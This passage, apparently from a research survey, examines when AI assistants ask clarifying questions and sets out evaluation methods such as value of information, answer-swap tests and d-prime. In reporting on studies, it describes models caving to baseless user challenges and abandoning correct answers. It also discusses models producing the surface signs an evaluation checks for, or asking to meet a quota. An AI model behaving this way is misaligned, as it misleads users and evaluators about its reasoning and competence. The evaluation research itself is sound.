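The researchers then instructed the model to ask clarifying questions when necessary and to use follow-ups. In the emotional support conversations, its follow-up rate rose from 11% to 42%, well above the human rate of 28%. It also began to ask for clarification, in 1.2% of turns, but it agreed with people about where to do so slightly less than chance would predict. This is an early sign that an instruction can make a model ask more without improving its timing. Human timing is only a rough standard, though, because people often disagree with each other about when to ask. Average kappa between people across the three acts was about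 0.38.

They also examined whether training was the cause. Training an open model further on pairs of preferred and rejected responses reduced its agreement with people on all three acts. In the data they used, 13.8% of preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones.

In their 2025 study, Shaikh and colleagues moved from simulated turns to real logs. They used conversations with OpenAI models from WildChat, whose users shared their data in exchange for free access, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, they used MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns. They report that the models initiated clarification in 2% of turns, a third as often as their users, who did so in 6%.

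That comparison is between people in one role and models in another. In MultiWOZ, the human assistants also clarified in only 2% of turns, so the rate doesn't distinguish a model from a person doing a similar job. Follow-up questions distinguish them better, since users asked 15.6 times as many as the models but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. The collections also involve different tasks, as the researchers acknowledge, which makes them hard to compare directly.

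The users' later turns are more revealing. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with models and in 3% with human assistants. Misunderstandings also tended to continue. In WildChat, the probability that a user's turn addressed a misunderstanding was 12% at the start and rose to 30% if the previous turn had addressed one. Such corrections are next-turn evidence about questions the assistant did not ask, and a coder who examined only the questions in the transcript would miss this evidence.

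The researchers used this idea to build a test called RIFTS. They trained a model to predict, from a user's message alone, whether the user's next turn would correct the assistant, clarify something or ask a follow-up. They selected 1,740 requests, such as "I need to remove a heart", for which the prediction was confident and matched what the user did next. Models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 23% on average, below the 33% expected from guessing. The models were right 96% of the time when the request called for no question, but asked the appropriate kind of question in only 2% of the other cases.

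These scores show that the models hardly ever asked questions, but they are weaker evidence that a question was needed in each case. Each label comes from what one user did after one older model's response. A user may correct a response to a clear request because the model made an avoidable mistake.

### When people guess and models ask

Later in 2025, Madge, Purver and Poesio reported a situation in which models asked more questions than people did (*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*). They used recorded dialogues from a building task in the game Minecraft, in which an architect who can see a target structure gives instructions to a builder, who places coloured blocks. They combined two existing sets of annotations for 100 dialogues, one marking questions and the other marking expressions that could refer to more than one thing.

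People asked 182 clarification questions in these dialogues and 218 questions to confirm something. The annotators had marked 40 ambiguous expressions of the kinds studied, but the researchers found only one near the subject of a later clarification question. Builders usually guessed, placed the blocks and then asked a question such as "like that?" They did ask about missing task details beforehand, with questions such as "what color blocks?"

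The researchers then gave several language models the dialogue up to the same points. Human builders asked about none of the 16 expressions that had more than one possible referent in the block world. Llama 3.3 70B asked relevant questions about five of them, DeepSeek-R1 8B about three and the older Llama 2 13B about none. For instance, when an architect referred to "the red end" of a row that was red at both ends, Llama 3.3 gave the coordinates of each end and asked which one the architect meant.

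People may have guessed because a wrong block is easy to remove. But guessing sometimes made a lot of extra work. When one architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", the builder guessed and later had to make extensive revisions. At the same point, a model generated a question about whether the architect wanted a mirror image. A question can be useful even when the person in the original dialogue didn't ask it.

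The builder prompt stated that the models "MUST include a question" if an instruction was potentially unclear or ambiguous, and the required output format had a field for one. Some of their questions may therefore reflect the prompt rather than a difference between people and models. Only one person judged which questions were relevant. Nobody answered the questions, so a coder cannot apply the last two checks in the coding procedure.

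The other checks can still separate questions that look alike. One architect asked for two orange blocks to the right of the last one, and the human builder wrote, "how should they be oriented". The model's question was whether the blocks already in place ran north to south or east to west. Madge and colleagues describe the two questions as similar, but only the architect knew how the new blocks should lie. The answer to the model's question should already have been in its prompt, which had a place for the current state of the world.

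### When the request certainly has a problem

Evaluators can more easily locate a trouble source if they put it there themselves. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude* reports a 2026 experiment with 2,600 mathematical word problems that have no answer, for example because information is missing, and 2,511 that can be solved. The five models tested were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Phi-4, Mistral 7B and a version of DeepSeek-R1.

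The models answered 85% to 98% of the solvable problems correctly. On the unanswerable ones, DeepSeek responded appropriately 18% of the time, and the others 40% to 45%. A response counted as appropriate if it was non-numeric and declined to commit to an answer, so the experiment did not specifically measure whether models ask questions. The models were also told to mark a final answer, which may have encouraged them to produce one.

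An automatic classifier found that 70% of Claude's wrong answers to unanswerable problems, and 42% of Phi's, mentioned that something was wrong with the problem, though the classifier was only 75% accurate. A model can thus point out a flaw in a request without asking about it, then carry on as if the request were fine. Coders should record such remarks separately.

### Finding repair automatically

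Reading thousands of transcripts by hand is slow, so software that could at least find the relevant turns would help. In *Mm, Wat?*, Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2025) trained a system to detect repair initiations in Dutch conversations between 19 pairs of people, who took turns describing and identifying unfamiliar shapes. The recordings contained 293 repair initiations, of which 252 offered a candidate understanding for the other person to confirm.

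The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 100 when there are neither. Hand-designed features of the wording scored 80.4, and features of the sound, such as pauses and loudness, scored 77.3. A system that combined these with features from pretrained language and speech models scored 94.6, but it still missed some short or subtly marked cases, including "sorry again?"

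Context on both sides helped. The score fell to 83.6 without the surrounding talk and to 80.2 with only the talk that followed. Adding as much context as the system could hold also lowered the score, to 88.3. This supports coding a question by what comes just before and after it rather than by the reply alone.

The system is likely to perform worse in ordinary use. Repair initiations are rare in natural talk, but the researchers trained and tested the system on roughly equal numbers of repair initiations and other segments. Its results imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the other segments. At that rate, if only one segment in twenty were a repair initiation, more than half of its detections would be false alarms. Typed dialogue with an assistant also lacks sound, which helped the system a lot. Even if a detector found every question perfectly, someone would still have to code them.

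### When the surface misleads

Smoothness is a poor guide to how well a conversation is going. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 40 people to solve puzzles with GPT-4.1. In each pair, a helper could see the target pattern, and a worker had to build it from four of 24 similar pieces. In half the sessions, the helper could also see the worker's board.

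Pairs solved fewer puzzles when the helper couldn't see the board. When people were helping the model, both sides also asked for and offered less clarification in this condition, although earlier research on human pairs suggested they would use more to compensate. An evaluator who took the lack of clarification as a sign of understanding would rate these conversations too highly.

The logs suggest why people may give up. In one session without a shared view, a worker asked the model, "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next piece. People are also less inclined to start repairing a misunderstanding with a machine than with a person. A user who says nothing about a pointless question may have accepted it or decided that objecting isn't worth the trouble.

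The assistant's use of an answer can also mislead a coder. In one session, a person told the model to place a cream piece with horizontal lines and then to rotate it. In the next puzzle, the person had to give the same instruction for the same piece. A coder who read only as far as the turn after the first instruction would miss that the model had not carried the information forward.

A response may also change because the model defers to the user. In the mathematics experiment, the researchers asked each model, "Shouldn't it be 36?", using the same arbitrary number for every problem. Claude then answered 36 1,127 times across the 2,600 unanswerable problems. A coder checking only whether the next turn used what the user had said would have to count those answers as using it. When "Are you sure?" was the only challenge, DeepSeek kept just 57% of its correct answers to solvable problems, although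 the user had given it no new information.

A model can also learn to produce every sign that the coding procedure looks for. Poelitz and colleagues point out that a model can generate clarifications and acknowledgements from patterns in language, without any shared plan or goal. Suppose the teacher requests a friendly letter, and the assistant that was instructed to ask something responds, "By 'friendly', do you mean warm or chatty?" The question quotes her words and offers two readings that she hasn't already chosen between. She replies "warm", and the assistant introduces its draft as "a warm letter to parents". This exchange would pass all five checks, even if the assistant would have written the same letter had she said "chatty". To find out whether her answer affected the letter, the evaluator has to change it and rerun the conversation.

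## Would a different answer have changed what the model did?

An evaluator who can rerun a conversation can change the user's answer to the assistant's question and see whether the assistant acts differently. An answer can greatly reduce the assistant's uncertainty without improving what it does, so it helps to consider these two effects separately when interpreting the result.

### Information and its value

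Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a room for next week's workshop. Her calendar lists four workshops, on Monday morning, Monday afternoon, Tuesday morning and Tuesday afternoon, and nothing suggests which one she means. Each reading of her request therefore has a probability of one in four. Entropy is a measure of this uncertainty. If the readings have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

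*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Four equally likely readings have an entropy of 2 bits. If an earlier message made one workshop 97% likely and the other three 1% each, the entropy would be only about 0.24 bits.

The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy afterwards, with each possible answer *y* weighted by its probability:

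EIG = *H*(before) − Σ *p*(*y*) *H*(after *y*).

If the assistant asks "Monday or Tuesday?", either answer narrows four equally likely workshops to two. This lowers the entropy from 2 bits to 1, a gain of 1 bit of information. Asking "Is the room for a workshop?" gains no information because the user's request already contains the answer.

Now suppose the office books its rooms only for whole days. "Morning or afternoon?" also halves the list and gains 1 bit, but the assistant still doesn't know which day to book, and it doesn't need the time of day. Both questions have the same information gain, although only the one about the day helps with the booking.

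Decision theory has a measure that tells them apart, the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set it out for AI agents. Let *b*(*θ*) be the probability that the agent gives to reading *θ*, and let *U*(*θ*, *a*) be how good action *a* is if that reading is correct. If the agent acts at once, the best result it can expect is

*V*(*b*) = max over *a* of Σ *b*(*θ*) *U*(*θ*, *a*).

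The value of a question is the improvement that its answer brings on average, where *b*ᵧ stands for the agent's probabilities after answer *y*:

VoI = Σ *p*(*y*) *V*(*b*ᵧ) − *V*(*b*).

Suppose a booking on the right day scores 1 and one on the wrong day scores 0. Without asking, the assistant's expected score is 0.5. Learning the day raises it to 1, so asking about the day is worth 0.5. Learning only the time of day leaves it at 0.5, so asking about the time is worth nothing.

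*Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for deciding when an agent should step in, assigns an answer no positive information value unless it changes what the agent believes, what it has permission to do, or how good its options are. Permission matters in cases like the old files in the shared folder, where a "yes" is worth having even if the assistant expects it.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an agent that asks a question only when it expects the answer to improve its response enough to outweigh the burden of asking. They compared it with agents that aimed to reduce uncertainty. On ambiguous factual questions, with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, the uncertainty-reducing agents were about as accurate but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

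### The break-even rule

The earlier rule, that an assistant should ask when *p* × *L* > *c*, follows from the value of information. Here *p* is the chance of a wrong guess, *L* is the loss from a wrong guess, and *c* is the loss from asking. An assistant that acts without asking has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, while one that asks loses only *c* if the answer settles the matter. If *L* is 10 and *c* is 1, the assistant should ask only when its chance of guessing wrong is above 10%.

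Many answers remove only part of the doubt. If a chance *p*′ of error remains after the answer, the assistant should ask when (*p* − *p*′) × *L* > *c*. In the same example, an answer that cut the chance of error from 10% to 4% would save only 0.6 on average, which is less than *c*. No question can save more than *p* × *L* on average, so if *c* is larger than that, better wording won't make the question worth asking.

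People seem to follow a rough version of this rule. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 people chose replies to questions such as a bar customer's "What drinks do you have?" Participants more often asked which kind of drink the customer wanted when the list was long and the customer was equally likely to want a cocktail or a soft drink, and they tended to give the whole list when it was short. Assistants can often cover every reading of a request too, and if that takes only two more lines, a question is worth asking only if it takes the user less effort than reading them.

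In a second experiment, 118 people rated how likely they were to ask before following an instruction. They were more inclined to ask when a mistake meant breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer than when it meant opening the wrong kitchen cabinet. They were also much more inclined to ask when there were two options instead of one, but a third option made no clear difference, so the number of options mattered less than the rule implies.

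A fixed confidence threshold doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. Dong and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which correctly guessing an animal earned 1 point and correctly guessing a medical diagnosis earned 10. When the penalty per question was low, an agent that calculated the value of each question scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best agent that asked whenever its confidence fell below a set level. Across all their tasks and question penalties, the agent that calculated value matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

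How much a wrong guess matters also depends on whether the user can correct it. If she can read a draft and say "no, the other one", she loses only the time it takes to notice and reply. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran a version of their test where a simulated user could correct the agent's response. With a small Llama model, their agent asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than every other method.

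Evaluators seldom have the numbers these calculations need. Both studies take their probabilities from language models' own estimates, which may be wrong, and how much weight to give the demand on a user's attention is a matter of judgement. An evaluator can avoid some of this guesswork by changing the user's answer and checking whether the model acts differently.

### The answer-swap test

In the answer-swap test, an evaluator replaces the user's answer with a different plausible one and checks whether the assistant's next action changes.

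1. Save everything the assistant had when it asked, including files, search results and hidden instructions. Keep its question word for word.
2. Decide what will count as a different action. For a letter to parents, this could be the drop-off time. It should not include a sentence that merely repeats the answer.
3. Write one or more alternative answers that a real user might give and that ought to lead to a different action. Match the original answer in length, politeness and detail.
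4. Run the assistant from that point many times with each answer, for example twenty times.
5. Compare the difference between answers with the differences among runs that had the same answer.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses similar edits to measure how faithfully models explain their answers. It changes only one piece of information in a question and checks that the edited question still makes sense. Swapped answers need the same check, because an answer that contradicts the rest of the conversation may change the assistant's response by confusing it.

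The repeated runs are necessary because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Suppose an assistant asks a traveller whether he wants to stay near the station or near the conference centre, and then chooses between two hotels. It books the Astoria in 12 of 20 runs when he says "station" and in 11 of 20 when he says "conference centre", so his answer makes almost no difference. But an evaluator who ran each version only once would see different hotels about half the time.

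To check whether a difference could be chance, the evaluator can pool the 40 runs, split them at random into two groups of 20, and repeat this a few thousand times. If the random groups often differ as much as the real ones, the test has found no effect. A result of 12 to 11 would fail this check, while 18 to 3 would almost never arise by chance. The evaluator could instead make the model always pick its most likely next word, which removes most of the variation but shows only one of the things the assistant might do for a user.

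The test gives a false positive when a different answer changes the action but the assistant didn't need to ask. In the example of the table for four, changing the answer to "six" changes the booking, even though the question was unnecessary. An assistant may also adapt to an answer when it shouldn't. If a user asks only for corrections to a paragraph with three typing errors, and then tells the assistant that children will read it, the assistant might rewrite the sentences in simpler words. The evaluator therefore has to judge whether the change helped the user.

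Simulated users can also cause false positives, because a language model playing a user may invent a preference to be helpful. *ABISS* (2026), a test of systems that turn questions into database queries, guards against this. Its simulated user answers from the information it has and states no preference on anything that information doesn't settle.

A false negative can come from a poor choice of alternative answer. Suppose an assistant planning a dinner asks whether any guest has allergies, and the user says no. If the evaluator changes the answer to "one of them is allergic to cats", the menu stays the same and the question looks performative. If the evaluator changes it to "one of them is allergic to nuts", the menu changes. Alternatives should include the rare answers that matter most.

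The test can also miss a question the assistant needed to ask if the assistant then ignores the reply. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) uses two scores to separate asking the wrong question from failing to use the reply. The first is the share of an agent's questions that asked for the right thing, and the second is the share that did so and were also followed by progress on the task.

### The answer-withholding test

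An assistant may follow an answer that it didn't need. An evaluator can check for this with an answer-withholding test, which reruns the conversation from the same saved point but replaces the user's answer with something neutral, such as "Use your best judgement." The evaluator then scores the results against what the user wanted and checks whether they are worse than results from runs with the true answer. In the table-for-four example, the assistant would book correctly with or without the answer.

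A reply gives the model another turn as well as information, and the extra turn alone may improve the result. A useful control is a reply of about the same length that contains nothing relevant. This neutral reply can also distort the comparison by making the model cautious, so that it prepares two versions or asks again. For that reason, it also helps to include some runs in which the model starts work without asking.

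The most likely false negative is a lucky guess. An assistant that has to choose between two meetings with Anna will move the right one half the time. *EgoUseBench* (2026), a test in which agents shop and search on websites while receiving a person's first-person view, shows how common this can be. In one part of the test, agents from four model families could ask which item the person meant. Reviewers examined all 78 successful runs and found that in 69 of them, at least two items were still plausible when the agent chose. Only three agents had received a reply that settled the matter. An evaluator who looked only at the successes would conclude that these agents did not need to ask. Evaluators can address this by repeating the runs and varying what the user wants, so that one guess cannot be right every time.

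The two tests work best together.

| | **The result is worse without the answer** | **The result is the same without the answer** |
|---|---|---|
| **A different answer changes the action** | The assistant needed the answer and used it. | The assistant follows the answer but could have managed without it, as with the table for four. |
| **A different answer changes nothing** | The assistant needed some reply before it would start, but not this information. | The question was idle, or the assistant ignored the answer. |

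The evaluator can separate the two possibilities in the last cell by checking whether the result suits each answer. If the assistant books Monday even when the user says Tuesday, it asked a good question but ignored the reply. Neither test shows why the assistant asked, so a useful question asked only to meet a quota would pass both.

### Finding the plausible answers

Both the entropy formula and the answer-swap test require a list of what the user might have meant. An evaluator can write that list by hand for a calendar with four workshops, but researchers have tried to get it from the models themselves for thousands of open-ended requests.

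In *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025), a model writes a clarifying question, then plays the user and answers it ten times. A second model groups the answers that mean the same, and each group's share of the answers serves as its probability. When the task was to translate "There, on the trunk." into French, the model asked what type of trunk this was. Of the five simulated answers the paper lists, three described the storage space of a car and two a storage chest, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. For a question about how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, four of the five listed answers meant awards she had won and one meant nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits.

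Zhang and Choi wanted to predict which responses would improve if the model asked a clarifying question. Their method did better than three alternatives in four of six combinations of model and task, but it scored only 0.50 to 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models, GPT-3 and two versions of Llama 2, are now several generations old. The method also has a weakness, because it measures how much the answers vary (their entropy), whether or not they call for different actions. Ten simulated users asked who would read a paragraph might name ten kinds of reader, and the entropy would be high even if the paragraph needed only three spelling corrections.

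Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, avoid this problem by counting readings according to the answers they lead to. In their example, the answer to "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. They use "clarification" to mean a rewritten request that spells out one reading, not a question to the user, and they set three requirements for it.

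- **Uniqueness:** the rewritten request has exactly one correct answer.
- **Faithfulness:** that answer is also a correct answer to the original request. A question about who voiced Mowgli in 1967 has one answer, but it is no longer about the snake.
- **Answer equivalence:** two rewritten requests count as the same clarification if they have the same answer, however different their wording.

If every correct answer has at least one such clarification, answers and groups of equivalent clarifications match one to one, so a researcher can count readings by counting answers.

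Tang and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. World ambiguity is the number of correct answers a request allows. Model ambiguity is the number of those answers a particular model can give. If a model has information about only the 2016 film, it can give just one of the question's two correct answers. Their method for estimating model ambiguity, CircleClar, checks whether the model can go from an answer to a clarification and back.

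1. The model lists all plausible answers to the original question, several times over. Suppose it names Holloway, Johansson and Bill Murray, who voiced the bear in the 2016 film.
2. The method merges answers that mean the same, such as "Johansson" and "Scarlett Johansson".
3. For each answer, the model rewrites the question so that this answer would be correct. For Holloway, it might ask who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film.
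4. The model answers each rewritten question several times from scratch.
5. The method keeps an answer if it is the most frequent reply and reaches a set share of the replies.

A model that knows both films will name Holloway and Johansson again, so both stay on the list. Murray should drop out, because he isn't the answer to any faithful version of the question about the snake. He would stay if the model rewrote the question to be about the bear, but Tang and colleagues report that such changes of meaning don't happen in practice.

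The researchers compared CircleClar's lists with the answers each model could reliably give when the question spelled out the intended reading. CircleClar had the best F1 score in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. On 1,000 ambiguous trivia questions, it scored 46.3 with the mid-sized model Qwen3-30B, compared with 24.5 for asking the model once to list every answer. With GPT-5.5, CircleClar scored 49.3 and the single request scored 46.9, so the extra steps helped much less.

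The model can also use the number of answers that survive to choose what to do next. It can decline if there are none, answer if there is one, and ask if there are several. This worked better overall than giving the model the same rule in words. Most earlier measures of ambiguity were little better than chance at detecting whether a question was ambiguous for the model itself.

CircleClar misses any reading that the model doesn't generate in the first step, and it keeps any factual error that the model repeats consistently. It also treats all remaining readings alike, so it can't show when one is far more likely than another. Entropy and the break-even rule both require that information.

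The evaluator should take alternative answers from world ambiguity, because a user may mean a film that the model has no information about. Model ambiguity helps explain the result. If the model asks "Which film?", gets the answer "the 1967 one" and still names Johansson, the question was sensible, but the model couldn't use the answer.

### How much the missing answer helps

Several studies have measured what an assistant gains from an answer, usually by comparing its results with and without one. Zhang and Choi did this with ready-made questions and answers, so that a badly worded question could not spoil the comparison. Clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy from 50% to 86% when it picked the intended translation of an ambiguous sentence, and from 52% to 62% on trivia questions. The smaller Llama 2 model's accuracy on translation fell from 50% to 43%. The researchers attribute this to its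 weak French, which suggests that a model can fail this kind of test because it lacks the skill to use the answer.

Toles, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, start with trivia questions that require several facts and delete one of those facts. For example, the model has to find out when the composer of "Persian Surgery Dervishes" was born, but the text gives only his name, Terry Riley, and not his date of birth. The model under test asks one question, a second model picks the best reply from a list of about forty facts, and a third model tries to answer the original question.

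They score the third model's answer three times: without the deleted fact (*R*ᵢ), with the reply (*R*ᵣ) and with all the facts (*R*꜀). The recovery rate is the share of the lost performance that the question brings back:

recovery = 100 × (*R*ᵣ − *R*ᵢ) / (*R*꜀ − *R*ᵢ).

On 400 examples, the score was 53.0 with a fact missing and 71.7 with all the information. Questions written by one of the researchers raised the score to 68.8, recovering 84.4% of the difference. GPT-4o's questions raised it to 61.6, recovering 46.2%. Some of GPT-4o's questions were about facts already in the text. For example, one task was to find the years in office of the president Roger Egeberg served under. The text said this was Nixon, but GPT-4o asked which president Egeberg had served under. The researcher asked when Nixon was president.

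Toles and colleagues also included a dummy that just repeated the original question, and it recovered 29.6%. They suspect that the second model tended to pick facts that shared words with whatever it received. Part of the gain in such a test can therefore come from how replies reach the model, and scoring an empty question measures that part. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

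Missing information hurts performance even more in practical work. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details such as error messages from descriptions of software faults, and the share of faults that a coding agent fixed fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They classed a question as answerable if only the full description contained the answer, redundant if the shortened one did too, and unanswerable if neither did. When models asked more questions, success often levelled off or fell, partly because the replies filled the agent's input with irrelevant material.

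*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that agents with unclear goals would succeed about 15 percentage points more often if they received the information they asked for. This figure comes from matched runs with complete instructions, so it assumes the user's replies would be as good as those instructions.

Current models still often ask about the wrong things. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users put 74 computer tasks into their own words, often leaving out requirements or adding new ones. Across nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, average task completion fell from 0.689 to 0.441. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Some of the others may have been useful in another way, such as getting permission for a purchase. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a clarifying question was not enough to recover the lost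 performance.

The same comparison can also serve as a training signal. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) reward a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer.

### Questions that carry no information

In a game, researchers can estimate information gain closely because they know every possible state of the board. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-player cooperative version of Battleship. The captain must sink ships hidden on an eight-by-eight grid, with at most 40 shots and 15 questions. The spotter sees the whole board but can answer only yes or no. The researchers turned each question into a short computer program and ran it on a large sample of boards consistent with everything the captain knew. If the answer was the same on every board, the captain could learn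 nothing from asking.

Llama 4 Scout, a small model, asked such empty questions 18.5% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6%, the 42 human players 2.8%, and GPT-5 0.2%. Because spotters make mistakes, the researchers assumed that one answer in ten was wrong, which limits the gain from a yes-or-no question to 0.53 bits. GPT-5 gained 0.47 bits per question, people 0.35, and Llama 0.24. GPT-5 and the human players asked about eight questions per game, while the two weaker models used nearly all of their fifteen.

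The researchers then had Llama propose several questions each turn and picked the one with the highest expected gain. Its empty questions almost disappeared, and its average gain doubled to 0.47 bits, the same as GPT-5's. But its score for hitting ships, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.37 to 0.39, because Llama still shot in much the same places. The score rose to 0.74 when a program that took account of every answer also chose the shots.

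## Do models ask when a request is unclear and hold back when it is clear?

Changing a user's answer shows whether one question affected one result. To find out what makes a model ask questions, an evaluator has to compare many requests, some missing a detail and some complete. An assistant that asks because it needs information should ask about the incomplete requests and carry out the complete ones without asking.

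The ask rate, the share of requests to which a model responds with a clarifying question, can't show by itself whether the model asks about the right requests. Suppose half the requests in a test leave out something important, and a model asks about half of all the requests. Its ask rate is 50% whether it asked about all the incomplete requests, only the complete ones, or a random half. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask, finds that some methods with similar ask rates on vague instructions differ substantially in how well they judge when a question is needed.

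### Matched pairs

To test whether a model asks only when a request is unclear, an evaluator can give it each request twice, in separate conversations, once complete and once with a needed detail removed. For example, "Book a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at seven" can be paired with "Book a table at Luigi's on Friday at seven." Almost everything except the missing detail stays the same. If the evaluator compared unrelated vague and clear requests instead, the vague ones might also be shorter or about harder subjects, and the model might be reacting to that.

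In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) built such pairs from mathematics problems. One complete problem gives a bicycle's speed as 20 feet per minute and asks for it in inches per second. Its incomplete versions leave out either the speed or the question.

*NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the request the same and changes the situation. Its tasks involve NFTs, digital tokens that record who owns an asset. In one example, a user wants to transfer a token to Bob but keep the money in an account attached to it. If the account is unlocked, the agent should withdraw the money and then transfer the token. If it is locked, the agent should stop, because the transfer would give Bob the money too. In other tasks, the agent has to ask the user to make a choice. Since the request has the same wording in both versions, a model can't succeed by reacting to phrases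 that sound vague.

The simplest way to score matched pairs is to count a pair as correct only if the model asks about the unclear request and doesn't ask about the clear one. A model that always asks or never asks gets no pairs right, and one that asks at random half the time gets about a quarter right.

### Discrimination and willingness to ask

Hearing tests have a similar problem. Someone who presses the button on every trial will catch every faint tone, but will also report tones that nobody played. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such tests, separates how well people can tell tone from silence from how readily they press the button. Its measure of the ability to tell them apart is called d-prime:

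*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

*H* is the proportion of incomplete requests for which the model asks a clarifying question, and *F* is the proportion for complete versions of the same requests. The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is about 0.84 and *z*(20%) is about −0.84.

A model that asks a clarifying question for 80% of incomplete requests and 80% of complete ones has a d-prime of 0.84 − 0.84 = 0, because it is no more likely to ask when something is missing. A model that asks for 80% of incomplete requests and 20% of complete ones has a d-prime of 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.7.

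| Ask rate, incomplete | Ask rate, complete | d-prime |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 5% | 1.6 |
| 95% | 50% | 1.6 |

The models in the last two rows are equally good at telling unclear requests from clear ones, but the last one asks much more readily. That model is preferable when a mistake would do much more harm than asking a question.

D-prime becomes infinite when either ask rate is 0% or 100%. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of times the model asked and 0.5 to the number of times it didn't before calculating each rate. D-prime is also imprecise in small tests. With 50 pairs, a d-prime of 1.7 could easily be off by 0.5 in either direction. Evaluators should therefore report both ask rates alongside d-prime.

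### Signs of a quota

A model that has learned to meet a quota of questions may show this over many conversations, most clearly by asking at the same rate whether or not anything is missing. An evaluator can check this without looking at individual pairs, by changing the proportion of incomplete requests. A model that responds with a question to roughly 80% of incomplete requests and 20% of complete ones will do so for roughly 26% of all requests if a tenth are incomplete, and 74% if nine tenths are. A model with a quota of 50% will stay near 50% in both tests.

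Another sign of performative questioning is that the question always comes at the same point in the conversation. Wu, Parish and colleagues (2022) collected 805 conversations for *INSCIT* in which one person looked things up in Wikipedia for another. The person answering asked for clarification more often in opening turns (18.8%) than in later ones (11.5%), and less often just after another clarification (7.6%) than at other times (12.2%). A model that asks in nearly every opening turn and never again behaves quite differently from these people.

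An evaluator can test whether a model relies on a message's position in the conversation by varying when the missing details arrive. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses conversations in which the user reveals a task's requirements one message at a time. In 21% of them, the user supplies everything needed early on, so a model can't tell from the turn number alone whether the request is complete.

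A model may also ask a fixed number of questions. To test this, an evaluator can remove one, two or three details from the same request and see whether the model asks more questions as more details are missing. If it asks three questions every time, even about the complete request, the number probably doesn't depend on the request.

None of these signs is proof. A clinic's assistant may open every conversation by asking for a date of birth because every task requires one. A model may also ask at a constant rate because it can't tell complete requests from incomplete ones, even if nobody has rewarded it for asking.

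### Recognizing ambiguity without asking about it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether models ask about ambiguity they can recognize. They used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a trivia dataset in which annotators marked the questions that had several readings. They tested ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

When the researchers told the models to judge whether each question was ambiguous, GPT-4.1 flagged 75.5% of the ambiguous ones. When they gave it the same questions to answer, it asked for clarification on only 0.3% of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, on 4.9%. The instruction to answer probably explains part of the gap between flagging ambiguity and asking about it.

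The word "knowing" also somewhat overstates GPT-4.1's ability to recognize ambiguity, since it flagged 51.8% of the clear questions too, giving it a d-prime of only 0.65. GPT-4 flagged far fewer questions, just 15% of the ambiguous ones and 5.9% of the clear ones, and its d-prime was 0.53. The two models were about equally poor at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, and differed mainly in how readily they labeled questions ambiguous.

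Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made most of the models ask even less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ask rate on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and Haiku's from 4.9% to 2.4%. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages act as a cue that the question is answerable, so the model commits to an answer. Haiku had asked about clear questions slightly more often than ambiguous ones, but with the passages its ask rate on clear questions fell further, from 5.4% to 0.5%. It therefore became more selective, although these percentages represent only a handful of questions.

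Huang and colleagues found a similar tendency not to ask in five models trained to reason at length before answering, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7. Given only a problem with a missing premise, the models asked for information 19% to 34% of the time. When an instruction invited them to ask if they needed to, they did so 44% to 56% of the time. On complete problems, they asked at most 8% of the time, with or without the instruction.

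The invitation affected the models differently. On the math competition problems, DeepSeek-R1's ask rate rose from 19% to 44% when a premise was missing and hardly changed when the problem was complete, so its d-prime rose from 0.94 to 1.63. Grok 3 mini's ask rate on problems with a missing premise rose from 32% to 53%, but it also asked about more of the complete problems. Its d-prime rose only from 1.36 to 1.46, so the invitation mostly made it more willing to ask.

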